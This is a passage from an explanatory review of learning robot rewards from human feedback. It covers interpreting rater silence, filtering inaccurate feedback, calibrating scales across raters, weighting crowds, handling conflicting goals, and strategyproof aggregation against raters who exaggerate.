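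- ε, the probability that the rater misjudges a move
- μ₊, the probability that she stays silent after a move she considers right
- μ₋, the probability that she stays silent after a move she considers wrong.

The probability of silence is then

after a right move: (1 − ε)·μ₊ + ε·μ₋

after a wrong move: ε·μ₊ + (1 − ε)·μ₋

Suppose ε = 0.05 and the rater mostly gives praise, so μ₊ = 0.1 and μ₋ = 0.9. She is silent after 14 percent of right moves and 86 percent of wrong ones. If the robot's estimate of the probability that a move was right is 50 percent, her silence lowers it to 14 percent. If the rater mostly punishes instead, the two μ values swap and silence raises the estimate to 86 percent. If μ₊ and μ₋ are equal, silence doesn't change the estimate.

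Loftin and colleagues asked people to train a virtual dog to chase away rats that approached from 12 positions. In two studies with volunteers, some recruited from dog-training groups, trainers gave mostly praise in 125 sessions, both praise and punishment in 93, mostly punishment in six, and hardly any feedback in three. Online workers used both much more often, in 85 percent of sessions with the standard dog.

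A second algorithm, I-SABL, infers the trainer's habits. Once explicit feedback has shown the right move for some positions, I-SABL can check how often the trainer was silent after right and wrong moves in those positions. In the second volunteer study, I-SABL learned the whole task in 50 percent of sessions, compared with 23 percent for a version of SABL that ignored silence. In the first study, that same version succeeded in 53 percent of sessions, while two algorithms that treated feedback as numerical rewards did so in 17 and 19 percent.

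Loftin and colleagues then used simulated trainers to measure how much wrong assumptions slow learning. In a grid world, the agent had to work out which of 192 possible policies the trainer wanted. The table shows the average number of steps this took.

| Trainer's habit | I-SABL, which infers the habit | SABL assuming both | SABL assuming mostly praise | SABL assuming mostly punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
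| Both praise and punishment | 44 | 47 | 67 | 66 |
| Mostly praise | 69 | 153 | 65 | Usually failed |
| Mostly punishment | 76 | 191 | Usually failed | 51 |

Ignoring a rater's silence slows learning, but misreading it usually prevents the agent from learning the task at all. If a designer knows nothing about the rater's habits, ignoring silence is therefore safer than guessing what it means, and inferring its meaning is better still.

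I-SABL assumes these habits stay the same. About 85 percent of sessions in the first volunteer study fitted one category throughout, but some trainers began by praising and later added punishment. The categories are also too coarse to show smaller changes.

Measured error rates were low, at 8.5 percent among volunteers and 3.4 percent in the first study with online workers. These rates cover only explicit feedback, on a task with an obvious right answer. Some participants blamed their mistakes on pressing the wrong button or reacting too late. SABL uses just the last signal given for each move, so people can correct a slip immediately.

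SABL does not use the strength of feedback, but Loftin and colleagues describe how it could. A strong signal could mean the rater is less likely to have made a mistake, so a 10 would be stronger evidence than a 6 that the move was right. They doubt that people use strength this way, because a rater may also punish harder out of frustration.

### When mistakes depend on the situation

Models with a fixed error rate usually treat mistakes as independent. With C = 0.7, Advise assigns a 99.98 percent probability that an action is right after ten "right" labels. But Cederborg and colleagues point out that a person who has misjudged a move once may well do so again. If she misunderstands the situation, her later labels for that action add no information.

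In *Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Inaccurate Feedback* (2020), Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz designed a filter called REPaIR for such mistakes. One of their examples is a teacher who doesn't know how far a robot arm's joints can turn. Her advice may be good in most positions but wrong near the joints' limits.

REPaIR checks feedback against a task reward that the designer knows to be correct. For each combination of move and feedback signal, it records the highest total reward of any run containing that combination. It then rescales these totals so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. The rescaled total is the trust score for praise of that move, and 1 minus the rescaled total is the trust score for criticism. The robot keeps feedback with a high trust score, reverses feedback with a very low one and ignores the rest.

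Suppose the totals range from −10 to 90, and the best run that included a certain move earned 80. Praise for the move gets a trust of 0.9 and criticism gets 0.1. With the thresholds used for policy shaping, 0.05 and 0.35, the robot keeps the praise and ignores the criticism. If the run had earned 90, criticism would get a trust of 0 and the robot would treat it as praise.

Kessler Faulkner and colleagues tested REPaIR on a simulated task of placing objects in two bins. The feedback was always correct in some states and always wrong in the others. They compared policy shaping plus REPaIR, at C = 0.8, to policy shaping alone at ten values of C. When feedback was correct in 40 percent of states, the version with REPaIR beat all ten versions without it. Across the six levels of feedback quality, it matched or beat at least 60 percent of those versions.

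With two algorithms that combine TAMER with a task reward, REPaIR beat at least 70 percent of the settings when feedback was correct in at most 40 percent of states. When feedback was more accurate, it beat at most 30 percent of them, and with perfect feedback it did worse than at least half. REPaIR needs no estimate of the rater's accuracy, but the researchers had to set the two thresholds for each task and algorithm.

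In a test on a real robot arm that learned to grasp a cup, an object detector gave the feedback instead of a person. The gripper completely blocked the camera's view of the cup in a quarter of the states. REPaIR performed slightly better than policy shaping at C = 0.8, but the differences between the methods were not significant (p = 0.44) after five runs each.

REPaIR checks people's scores against a correct reward, so it works only for tasks where somebody can write that reward, even a simple one for success or failure. It can't check the scores if people are giving them because nobody can write the reward.

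### Changing the questions

A designer can also try to prevent errors by changing how the robot asks for feedback. One option is to label points on the scale, such as 0 for "moved away from the button", 5 for "moved closer" and 10 for "pressed it". These labels could give the rater a rule for partial credit and a fixed standard to return to.

Labels do not guarantee stable scores, however. The slider in the virtual dog experiment had labels, but people's scores still depended on the dog's past behaviour. Those labels described the reward or punishment for the dog, so labels that describe the behaviour might work better.

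The scoring interface in *Boosting Feedback Efficiency* uses examples instead of labels. Next to each new trajectory, it shows four old ones, two with the closest predicted returns and two with the most similar paths. Users can skip trajectories they find hard to judge. The human test had only a handful of users and no group without the examples, so it doesn't show whether seeing them made scores more consistent. The examples could also lead users to repeat old scoring mistakes.

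A designer can use repeated clips to correct drift as well as detect it. In the opening example, the three scores rose by 2, 2 and 1 points, an average of 1.7. Subtracting 1.7 from every score in the second session would put both sessions on roughly the same scale. Unlike ranking, this keeps any real improvement in the robot's new clips, because the correction is calculated only from the old ones.

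Three clips are too few for a reliable correction. If each score has a random error of about 1.5 points, it takes about 18 repeated clips to estimate the drift with a standard error of half a point. At the pace of the button study, that would add nearly three minutes to a session. The correction also assumes that the rater shifts all scores equally, and it cannot show which session reflects her real standard.

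The repeats work best if the rater doesn't recognise them. Cederborg and colleagues disguised theirs by mirroring the Pac-Man videos left to right. They used the mirrored videos to test new instructions, telling half of the participants that Pac-Man would take silence as approval and the other half that it would take silence as criticism. Agents trained on the first group's feedback averaged 447 and 371 points on the two boards, compared with 459 and 410 for the second group. So a sentence in the instructions can change how useful the feedback is.

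Finally, the robot can choose which trajectories to have rated. *Boosting Feedback Efficiency* predicts the return of each new trajectory, sorts the trajectories into one cluster for each score it will request, and requests a score for the trajectory nearest the centre of each cluster. The rater sees trajectories that range from poor to good instead of nearly identical ones, so a small error is less likely to reverse the order of two of them. Early in training, however, the predictions are poor, and trajectories with different predicted returns may look the same to the rater.

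## How can scores from several people be combined?

Ana scores three clips of the button-pressing arm 7, 8 and 9. Ben scores three different clips 2, 4 and 6. If a learner pools the six scores, Ana's worst clip ranks above Ben's best. Her clips may be better, or she may just use higher numbers. Raters often use the same scale differently. In the button study by Yu and colleagues, a typical rater's scores differed significantly from those of 84 percent of the others, although everyone saw the same clips. The six scores alone are not enough to tell whether Ana saw better clips or scored more generously, so every remedy needs an extra assumption or extra data.

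### Putting raters on the same scale

The simplest remedy is to standardise each rater's scores by subtracting her average and dividing by her standard deviation. Ana's scores have an average of 8 and a standard deviation of 1, and Ben's have an average of 4 and a standard deviation of 2. Both sets become −1, 0 and 1, so the learner treats Ana's worst clip and Ben's worst clip as equally good.

Standardising works only if both raters saw clips of similar quality. If Ben rated the arm on its first day of training and Ana on its last, standardising removes the arm's improvement from the scores. In *Calibration with confidence*, MacKay, Kenna and colleagues (2015) make the same objection to assessment panels that shift every assessor's average to a common value. In *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, Wang and Shah (2018) quote the programme chair of a 2012 machine learning conference, who tried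 normalising reviewers' scores and "generally found it significantly harmful". Shuffling the clips before handing them out makes similar quality more likely, but only if each rater gets a large batch.

Clips that both people score provide a direct link between their scales. Suppose Ana gives such a clip an 8 and Ben gives it a 5. If their scales differ by a constant offset, it is 3 points, and Ben's other scores become 5, 7 and 9 on Ana's scale. But then Ana gives a second shared clip a 6 and Ben gives it a 1, which is a gap of 5 points. A constant offset no longer fits, but a line with a slope does:

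Ana's score = 5.5 + 0.5 × Ben's score

Ben's 2, 4 and 6 become 6.5, 7.5 and 8.5, so his worst clip ranks below all of Ana's and his other two fall between hers.

Two shared clips are too few to rely on. If Ben had given the second one a 3, the slope would be 1 instead of 0.5, and his lowest score would become 5 instead of 6.5. Errors of that size were common in the button study. A line also can't correct for a nonlinear relationship between two people's scales, such as one where Ben's 2 matches Ana's 1 but his 3 matches her 9.

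Not every pair of raters has to share clips. MacKay and colleagues use a model that goes back to the statistician Ronald Fisher's work on crop trials:

score = quality of the clip + rater's offset + error

Least squares then finds the qualities and offsets that best fit all the scores. If Ana and Ben both rated one clip, and Ben and Carla both rated another, the model can compare Ana's offset with Carla's. But if the raters form two groups with no clip in common, adding 3 points to every offset in one group and subtracting 3 from the quality of each clip it rated leaves the fit unchanged. The scores therefore don't determine which group saw better behaviour.

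MacKay and colleagues also ask assessors how uncertain they are about each score. A score with an uncertainty of 5 points gets nine times the weight of one with an uncertainty of 15. In a simulation with 15 assessors and 3,000 objects scored out of 100, simple averaging was off by about 10 points with two assessors per object, and it needed more than six per object to reduce the error to 6 points. The offset model reached the same error with only two or three, and using the stated uncertainties reduced the error by about one more point. The simulation favours the method, because the simulated assessors had constant offsets and knew their own uncertainty. Each also scored about 400 objects or more, which makes an offset easy to estimate.

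A learner can instead keep only the order of each rater's scores. Ana's and Ben's scores then each give three comparisons, but none compares one of her clips with one of his. A reward model can still learn from both people, because all six comparisons constrain the same function from states and actions to rewards. This approach works with any scale that preserves order, but it discards the sizes of the gaps between scores. Kharyal and colleagues avoided pooling by training separate reward models for each participant, so a 3 from someone with four rating classes didn't have to mean the same as a 3 from someone with twelve.

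### Scores can beat ranks even on unknown scales

Wang and Shah proved that scores can contain usable information beyond ranks even when nothing is known about the raters' scales, contrary to what many researchers believed. In their basic setting, two raters each score one of two items, assigned at random. Each rater gives better items higher scores, but the scales can otherwise take any form. Because each person scores only one item, the ranks contain no information, so anyone who uses only ranks has to guess which item is better and is right half the time.

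Choosing the item with the higher score is no more reliable. Suppose Ana would give a good clip a 9 and a bad one a 7, while Ben would give them a 6 and a 2. If the two clips are split between them at random, Ana's score is higher whichever clip she gets, so this rule is also right half the time.

Wang and Shah's rule chooses the item with the higher score with a probability that grows with the gap between the scores:

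P(choose the higher score) = (1 + w)/2, where w = gap/(1 + gap)

| Clip Ana gets | Ana's score | Ben's score | Gap | Chance that the rule picks the good clip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 9 | 2 | 7 | 94% |
| Bad | 7 | 6 | 1 | 25% |

Both cases are equally likely, so the rule is right 59 percent of the time. It gains more in the first row than it loses in the second because the gap is larger when the better clip has the higher score. This holds for any two scales that give better clips higher scores. If the better clip gets the higher score in both cases, the rule is right more than half the time in each.

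The random choice is essential. A fixed rule that always picks the higher score fails with raters like Ana and Ben, and one that picks the lower score for some pairs of scores fails when two well-calibrated raters give those scores. Collecting more scores doesn't help either, since each new rater has their own unknown scale. Wang and Shah prove that comparing means or medians is not guaranteed to beat guessing, however many people score each item. They instead pair up the raters, apply the random rule to each pair and take a majority vote.

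The protection makes the rule less accurate when raters are well calibrated. In one simulation with two perfectly calibrated raters, the rule was right about 62 percent of the time, while picking the higher score would always have been right. When one rater added a full point on a scale from 0 to 1, the rule was right about 55 percent of the time.

The result is more useful to robot learning as a principle than as a method, because having two raters score a few dozen of the same clips would usually reveal far more about their scales. Wang and Shah also exclude quick crowdsourced tasks, where people's scores may not match their own rankings, and scoring three-second clips is similar to such a task. Still, the result means that a large gap between two people's scores is better evidence than a small one, even if nobody knows their scales.

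### Finding the reliable raters without an answer key

Raters also differ in how often they are right. Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2025), in *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe a 1979 model by Dawid and Skene as one of the earliest to estimate this explicitly. It estimates the true answers and the raters' error rates together:

1. Start with a guess at each answer, such as the majority vote.
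2. Estimate each rater's accuracy from how often she matches the current answers.
3. Recalculate the probability of each answer, giving accurate raters more weight.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the estimates stop changing.

Suppose one rater is right 90 percent of the time and two others are right 60 percent of the time. If the accurate rater calls a move good and the other two call it bad, the majority vote is "bad". Weighting each rating by the rater's accuracy instead gives odds of (0.9/0.1) × (0.4/0.6)² = 4 to 1 that the move is good, or a probability of 80 percent.

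Agreement can reveal accuracy because accurate raters agree with others more often. If two raters are right with probabilities p and q, and their errors are independent, then

2 × agreement − 1 = (2p − 1)(2q − 1)

In the example, the accurate rater agrees with each of the others 58 percent of the time, and they agree with each other 52 percent of the time. The left side is therefore 0.16 for each pair that includes the accurate rater and 0.04 for the remaining pair. For the accurate rater, (2p − 1)² = 0.16 × 0.16/0.04 = 0.64, so p is 90 percent. An accuracy of 10 percent would fit equally well if the other two were also mostly wrong, so these methods assume that most raters do better than chance.

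The assumption that raters make independent errors is harder to defend. Raters can share a bias, and if most of them praise the same poor move, their agreement makes them look accurate. Full scales also require more data from each rater. With eleven possible scores and eleven true levels, a table of how often a rater gives each score at each level has 121 entries, too many to estimate reliably from 100 scored clips. Most work on robots and games therefore uses binary feedback or comparisons.

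In *Crowd-PrefRL*, Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern (2024) apply the agreement idea to comparisons. Their algorithm computes a weight for each rater from the pattern of agreement among all of them, then takes a weighted vote. They simulated 100 crowds each of 7, 11 and 15 people, with most individual error rates between 15 and 40 percent. The weighted vote made fewer errors than a majority vote in about 90 percent of crowds, and nearly always fewer than the best single rater. The improvement over the majority vote was usually below four percentage points, and larger when raters differed more in accuracy.

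In a crowd chosen because weighting should help, agents trained on the weighted votes earned more reward in all three simulated walking and running tasks. In another crowd, weighting made little difference, as expected. The method needs every rater to answer every question, so a crowd of 15 takes 15 times as much human effort as one rater.

*MTIRL* (Guo, Norman and Gerding, 2022) updates a trust value for each rater after every vote. The value starts at 0.5. If the system gives a move an 80 percent chance of being good and a 20 percent chance of being bad, the difference is 0.6. Raters who called the move good then gain 0.6 points of positive evidence, and the others gain 0.6 points of negative evidence. Trust is (positive evidence + 1)/(all evidence + 2), so after a first vote it rises to 0.62 for the first group and falls to 0.38 for the second. The system also collects more votes on moves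 when its confidence is low.

With 50 simulated raters, of whom about five answered each question, this method was more accurate than majority voting except when all raters were equally reliable and right less than 75 percent of the time. In a grid world with five raters who were right 70 percent of the time on average, agents performed about 90 percent as well as the best solution, compared with 70 percent for a single rater. Asking about every move took roughly ten times as many answers and worked less well, because later mistakes could overwrite correct answers.

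If the robot has a task reward, it can estimate each rater's accuracy by comparing their judgements with its own experience, as Yamagata and colleagues do. Their algorithm combines raters by multiplying the odds from each person's judgements, which automatically reverses the answers of anyone who is usually wrong. In their Pac-Man test, combined feedback from all eight simulated raters sped up learning, and estimating each rater's accuracy worked better than assuming everyone was 80 percent accurate. A low estimate may also mean that the task reward is wrong, so an engineer should check both the reward and the rater before dismissing the rater.

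Erskine and colleagues added a rule that requests feedback on the moves the agent is least sure about. They tested it with four simulated raters on simulated insulin dosing. One virtual adult's blood sugar was in the target range 61 percent of the time without feedback, 80 percent with feedback on random moves and 89 percent with feedback on uncertain moves. These tests show that feedback helped, especially on uncertain moves, but not that weighting the raters helped, because there was no comparison run that treated all four as equally reliable.

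Researchers program simulated raters to make independent mistakes. None of these four studies collected feedback from people, so it is still unknown how well the methods cope with biases that human raters share.

### When raters want different things

The methods so far assume that a right answer exists, but people may want different things. Suppose a delivery robot can drive at a slow, medium or fast speed. Ana scores these speeds 9, 4 and 1, and Ben scores them 1, 4 and 9. The averages are 5, 4 and 5, so medium speed is the worst choice by average score. If both had given it a 7, it would have been the best.

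Each person's ranking is the same in both cases, so rankings can't show whether a compromise would work. Scores can show this only if Ana's 7 means roughly the same as Ben's. Miscalibration is a greater problem when people disagree about goals, because the learner then has to weigh one person's satisfaction against another's.

Reliability estimates can also count disagreement as error. If most raters like a fast robot, a rater who consistently prefers a slow one will seem to be wrong most of the time. An algorithm that reverses the answers of raters who seem inaccurate would then treat her complaints about speed as evidence that the robot should drive faster.

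The pattern of errors can help separate careless raters from raters with a different goal. A careless rater agrees with the others about as often as chance predicts, while raters who share a different goal disagree with the majority but agree with each other. Chhan and colleagues simulated 15 users of a hopping robot, of whom 11 wanted it to move forward and four wanted it to jump high. The weights separated the groups without any information about their goals. With 150 users split 110 to 40, the algorithm found both groups and recovered each group's preferences with an error of about 1 percent or less.

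This worked only while the robot was partly trained. After more training, the robot's better runs went both farther and higher, so the groups agreed on nearly every comparison and the algorithm found only one group. To discover a conflict, a designer has to show people clips in which doing better on one goal means doing worse on the other.

Another option is to check whether each rater scores consistently. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, propose this for people who judge language-model answers, because such people can legitimately disagree and no true label exists. Raters of robot clips could be tested the same way by showing them some clips twice. This would catch random clicking without penalising unusual tastes, but somebody who gave every clip an 8 would also pass.

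### One reward, several, or a compromise

If each user has her own robot, the learner can fit a separate reward model for each person. Kim and Choi (2026), in *To Go Far, Go Together*, found that this can serve some users poorly even when their reward models are accurate, because some rewards are much harder to optimise than others. Their algorithm, CurriPO, trains a policy on one user's reward, saves it, and starts training for another user from the most suitable saved policy. A user who wants a robot to run fast can thus benefit from a policy trained for a user who wants a moderate speed. Each user finally gets the saved policy that does best under her own reward model.

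With 12 simulated users who preferred different speeds and never made errors, average satisfaction was about a third higher than with the best alternative. When users of a hopping robot cared about both speed and height, average satisfaction was nearly double that of the best alternative. The reward models were learned from comparisons, not scores, and each user's goal was a simple formula, so the study does not show how many scores a real person would have to give.

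When each person gives little feedback, grouping users may work better. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduced PREC, which learns a few reward models from good-or-bad labels. It assigns each user to the model that best explains that user's labels, refits the models and repeats. Every user also slightly influences the other groups' models, which keeps a small group's model from fitting its members' mistakes. The designer chooses the number of groups, and fewer groups mean fewer policies to test for safety.

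The researchers simulated 30 users, who each labelled 50 or 100 clips. With three or five groups, PREC did better than a single shared reward or a separate reward for each user in all four walking and running tasks. The advantage largely persisted when the researchers corrupted 16 or 28 percent of the labels. This supports grouping users when labels are scarce. With enough labels, separate models should catch up, since a group's reward only approximates each member's.

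Neither method helps when several people share one robot in the same room. *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) proposes resolving conflicts between their preferences through gradual argumentation, in which each argument has a numerical strength that supporting arguments raise and opposing ones lower. According to the paper, a language model could also choose between the preferences, but its decisions might be biased and hard to explain.

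Somebody has to decide what counts as a fair compromise, whichever method is used. Suppose one policy gives three users satisfactions of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, while another gives each of them 0.6. The first has the higher average, at 0.63. The second is better for the worst-off user and has the higher geometric mean, which penalises inequality, at 0.6 against 0.43. Kim and colleagues report all three kinds of measure, and PREC did well on each. When the measures rank the policies differently, collecting more scores will not settle which policy to choose. Maximising the average also gives users a reason to exaggerate.

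## What if raters choose scores to get their way?

Five people share a delivery robot, and each tells it how fast they want it to drive, on a scale from 0 to 10. The speeds they actually want are 3, 4, 5, 6 and 9. If the robot drives at the mean of their answers, honest answers give a speed of 5.4. But the person who wants 6 can answer 9 instead, which raises the mean to 6.

A strategic rater chooses a score for its effect on the robot rather than to report a judgement. Raters have a reason to do this when several of them affect one robot, want different things, and care what it ends up doing. Someone who overpraises a clumsy move to encourage the robot also has the score's effect in mind, but she isn't strategic in this sense because she wants the robot to learn her real goal. A lenient rater isn't strategic either, since she uses higher numbers for the same opinion.

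One person's exaggeration can give others a reason to exaggerate too. If the person who wants 5 notices the exaggeration, she can report 0, which brings the mean back to 5. *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems* (Puppe and Rollmann, 2021) describes where this ends. Nobody can gain by changing her report once everyone who wants more than the outcome reports the highest possible number and everyone who wants less reports the lowest, with at most one person in between. In the example, the reports become 0, 0, 5, 10 and 10, and the speed is 5. On a scale from 0 to 20, they would become 0, 0, 0, 10 and 20, and the speed would rise to 6 even though nobody's wishes had changed.

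### Why the median works for a single speed

The median of the five honest reports is 5, and it stays at 5 when the person who wants 6 reports 9. A report can move the median only by crossing it. Someone who wants the robot to go faster than the median can cross it only by reporting a speed below it, which slows the robot down or changes nothing. The reverse is true for people who want the robot to go slower, and the person in the middle already gets the speed she wants. The median is therefore strategyproof, meaning nobody gains by misreporting, whatever the others report.

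Moulin (1980) proved in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness* that every strategyproof rule of this kind is a variant of the median if it treats everyone alike and never picks an outcome that they would all agree to change. Each variant adds fewer fixed votes than there are people. For example, an engineer who wants the robot to be cautious could add two permanent votes for a speed of 2. The median of the seven votes is 4, and the five users still have no reason to lie.

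The result requires that the options lie on a line and that each person's satisfaction falls steadily on both sides of their ideal, which economists call single-peaked preferences. Suppose the person who wants 9 would accept 4 as her second choice, because she could then walk beside the robot, but dislikes everything between 4 and 9. If she honestly reports 9, the median is 5, but if she reports 3, it falls to 4, which she prefers.

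### Why it fails for scores

Raters usually score several behaviours instead of naming an ideal. Suppose three people score three driving styles, and the robot adopts the one with the highest total.

| Rater | Slow | Medium | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Ben | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| Carla | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Total | 16 | 17 | 14 |

If everyone scores honestly, medium wins. If Ana gives slow a 10 and the others a 0, the totals become 18, 13 and 12, and she gets her favourite. This works because, with averaging, every point she adds to slow or takes from medium helps slow beat medium. If Ben and Carla do the same for their own favourites, every style gets a total of 10, and the scores no longer show that medium was a reasonable compromise.

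*Preference intensity representation* (Nuñez and Laslier, 2014) shows the same effect in a theory of large elections. If voters are strategic, two rules that add up scores lead to the same results whenever they have the same extreme ballots. A scale from 0 to 10 then works like a choice between approving and not approving each option. An earlier version, *Overstating* (Nuñez and Laslier, 2010), adds that voters in small electorates need not exaggerate. That matters for robots, which typically have few raters, but the example with three people shows that exaggerating can still help someone get their way.

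Raters can still gain by lying if the robot chooses the style with the highest median score. With honest scores, the medians for slow, medium and fast are 5, 6 and 5, so medium wins again. If Carla gives slow and medium a 0 and fast a 10, the medians become 3, 4 and 5, and fast wins. If the robot instead asked each person only for their favourite speed and took the median, it would choose medium. Nobody could gain by lying, because all three people have single-peaked preferences over speed.

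When preferences can take any form, changing the question no longer helps. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, covers rules that choose an outcome from people's rankings without randomness. If three or more outcomes are possible, such a rule is strategyproof only if one person always decides. A more general theorem by Gibbard also covers scores. With only two possible outcomes, a majority vote is strategyproof.

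The robot could also pick one rater at random and follow her scores, which gives her no reason to lie. In the example, the robot would then use each style a third of the time, for an average total of 15.7, compared with 17 for medium. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) studies this rule, called random dictatorship, for AI systems in general, and finds that training on anonymous human feedback can amount to it under certain conditions.

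### Do people exaggerate when it pays?

People sometimes distort the numbers that a prediction system learns from to get their way. *Tight Efficiency Guarantees for Strategyproof Linear Regression* (Huang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the fashion company Zara, which used its store managers' shipment requests to forecast demand. Managers frequently inflated their requests when popular items were scarce.

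Puppe and Rollmann tested the behaviour in a laboratory. Groups of five divided a budget among three projects, and each person had a most preferred division. The outcome was either the mean of the five proposals or the median for each project, rescaled to fit the budget. Under the mean, people made extreme proposals when they could easily see that this would help them, and did so less often when the best strategy was hard to work out.

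More people were truthful under the median, though still fewer than the researchers had expected. People whose proposals couldn't affect the outcome often proposed something other than their true ideal. The median is strategyproof, so they couldn't gain by lying, but they had nothing to lose by it either. Such reports would do no harm to a robot that used only the median, but they would mislead one that also fitted a separate reward model to each person. Participants were still significantly better off on average under the median than under the mean.

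Rescaling also gives people a way to cheat. In one of Puppe and Rollmann's examples, the medians of the honest proposals are 10, 10 and 60 percent of the budget, which add up to only 80. Rescaling turns them into 12.5, 12.5 and 75. A person who wants 20, 20 and 60 can propose 35, 35 and 30. The medians then become 10, 10 and 30, which rescale to the 20, 20 and 60 she wants. Two of the four situations in the experiment offered an opportunity like this, but no participant managed to exploit it.

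Manipulation also depends on how much people know about each other. In *(When and how) do voters try to manipulate?*, Kube and Puppe (2009) ran laboratory elections under the Borda count, in which voters rank the options and higher-ranked options get more points. Surprisingly few people manipulated their votes, even when they knew the others' preferences, but significantly more did when they also saw how the others had voted. Hiding each rater's scores from the other raters could therefore reduce manipulation in a rating system.

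There appears to be no published experiment in which people with conflicting aims scored a real robot and could gain by giving false scores. Chhan and colleagues and Yamagata and colleagues each studied several trainers, but these were simulated people who made mistakes or wanted different things, and did not choose their feedback to outmanoeuvre one another. The closest to a hostile trainer was a simulated rater in Yamagata and colleagues' study that was usually wrong, but the algorithm could reverse the rater's labels because the error rate never changed. A real opponent could answer correctly until the algorithm treated her as reliable, and then start to lie.

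### How one rater can distort a learned reward

In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) analyse the problem for robots and other systems that learn a policy from several people. Each of k raters has her own reward function, a weighted sum of known features. She says which behaviour she prefers in each of n fixed pairs, with random errors that follow the Bradley-Terry model. A strategic rater chooses false weights and answers as if they were her own. The learner tries to find the policy with the highest average return across the raters' true reward functions.

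Suppose Ana cares only about speed and Ben only about quietness. The robot has two driving modes. The balanced mode scores 0.5 on both features, and the sporty mode scores 0.75 on speed and 0 on quietness. With honest weights, the balanced mode totals 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 and the sporty mode 0.75, so the robot chooses the balanced mode. Now Ana pretends to dislike quietness as much as she likes speed. Under her false weights, the balanced mode gives her 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so its total falls to Ben's 0.5. The sporty mode still totals 0.75, so the robot chooses it, and Ana's true reward rises from 0.5 to 0.75.

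Kleine Buening and colleagues also show that a single strategic rater can cause almost unlimited damage. In their construction, the rater claims to care about a feature that nobody values. Suppose four people each give a weight of 2 to successful deliveries, and Ana gives a weight of 1 to a pleasant hum. The robot can either deliver 90 percent of its parcels, or deliver none, hum at a level of 0.1 and flash its lights at full brightness. If Ana claims to care only about the lights, with a weight of 8, the second option gets a total of 8 and the first gets 4 × 2 × 0.9 = 7.2, so the robot stops delivering parcels. Ana gains 0.1, and each of the others loses 1.8.

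One defence is to rescale everyone's weights to the same overall size, so that nobody can claim to care more than the others. This would stop Ana's trick with the lights, because the useful mode would then total 3.6 and the useless one 1. But she could still get the sporty mode chosen by pretending to dislike quietness. Her false weights would be 0.71 and −0.71 after rescaling, and the sporty mode would still win by 0.53 to 0.50.

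### What honesty costs

A strategyproof method, one that removes every incentive to lie, can perform poorly. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, such a method with k raters achieves only 1/k of the best possible average return (a fifth with five raters), however much feedback it collects.

The proof treats each choice among policies as an election. By the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, a strategyproof method must let one rater decide or limit itself to two fixed options. Suppose there are five raters and the method always follows Ana. Her favourite policy is worth 1 to her and almost nothing to the other four, while another policy is worth nearly 1 to all five. The robot still picks Ana's favourite, which is worth about 1 in total, although the other policy is worth nearly 5. If the method is limited to two options, both may be worthless to everybody. Choosing randomly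 between such methods has the same worst case.

This bound covers all kinds of preferences, so a method can do better when the possible preferences or policies are restricted. Kleine Buening and colleagues propose one such method, Pessimistic Median of MLEs. An MLE (maximum likelihood estimate) is the set of weights that makes a rater's answers most probable.

1. The algorithm estimates each rater's weights separately from her own comparisons.
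2. Around each estimate, it marks out a range of weights that could plausibly have produced her answers.
3. It takes the median of the raters' weights for each feature, and repeats this for every combination of plausible weights.
4. It judges each policy by the least favourable of these medians and picks the policy that does best on that test.

If the algorithm knew everyone's reported weights exactly, it would be strategyproof. Because it has to estimate them, lying can still pay a little. The possible gain is at most proportional to

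κ·√(d/n)

where d is the number of features and κ measures how poorly a rater's comparisons cover the policies that the robot could adopt. Four times as many comparisons halve the gain. The comparisons have to cover all possible policies, including bad ones, because a lie could lead the robot to any of them.

The guarantee rests on the strong assumption that the robot can set the average level of each feature independently of the others. It must be able to drive with any combination of speed and noise, for instance. The best policy then sets each feature to its maximum if the median weight is positive and to its minimum if it is negative. Raters gain nothing by exaggerating a weight because only its sign matters, and the algorithm in effect holds a majority vote on each feature. But robots often have to trade one feature against another. On the bumpy floor, for example, the robot with the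 cup of water could not reach the table without spilling.

The gap between the method's policy and the best one is also bounded. One part of the bound shrinks in proportion to √(d/k) as the number of raters, k, grows. The other part comes from estimation error and grows in proportion to k·√(d/n), where n is the number of comparisons per rater. Keeping this second part constant when the number of raters doubles therefore requires four times as many comparisons from each rater.

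The part that shrinks with more people relies on the median weight approaching the mean weight. The proof derives this from limits on how widely the weights vary, but it requires a population whose median and mean are equal. Suppose three in five people give speed a weight of 1 and two in five give it a weight of −4. The median is 1 and the mean is −1. However many people take part, a robot using the median drives as fast as it can, although users would be better off on average if it drove as slowly as it can. Using the median prevents people from exaggerating how strongly they feel, but it also leaves out real differences in how strongly they feel.

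### From comparisons to scores

The raters in this model give comparisons, which limits how they can exaggerate. A rater can only suggest a strong preference by choosing one behaviour more consistently than an honest person with a mild preference would. With scores, she can exaggerate in a single answer by giving one behaviour a 10 and the other a 0. But a bounded scale limits the damage, since one of five raters can move an average on a scale from 0 to 10 by at most 2 points.

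Raters can also manipulate comparisons. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes work by Siththaranjan and colleagues, who found that ordinary preference learning can combine people's comparisons in the same way as the Borda count. A rater can therefore gain by ranking her favourite's closest rival last. The paper's suggested defences include voting rules that are harder to manipulate and reward models that represent differences between people.

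The median method should carry over to scores in broad terms. A learner could use regression to fit each person's weights to their scores, then take the median weight for each feature. The argument for strategyproofness still applies if the fitted weights are exact. With real scores, the learner would need new estimates of the fitting error. Kleine Buening and colleagues leave other models of feedback to future work.

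Huang and colleagues study a setting in which each person reports one number and a linear model makes predictions for everybody. Each person wants the prediction for her own case to be as close as possible to her true number. Similarly, a rater who scored one clip would want the reward model to agree with her about that clip.

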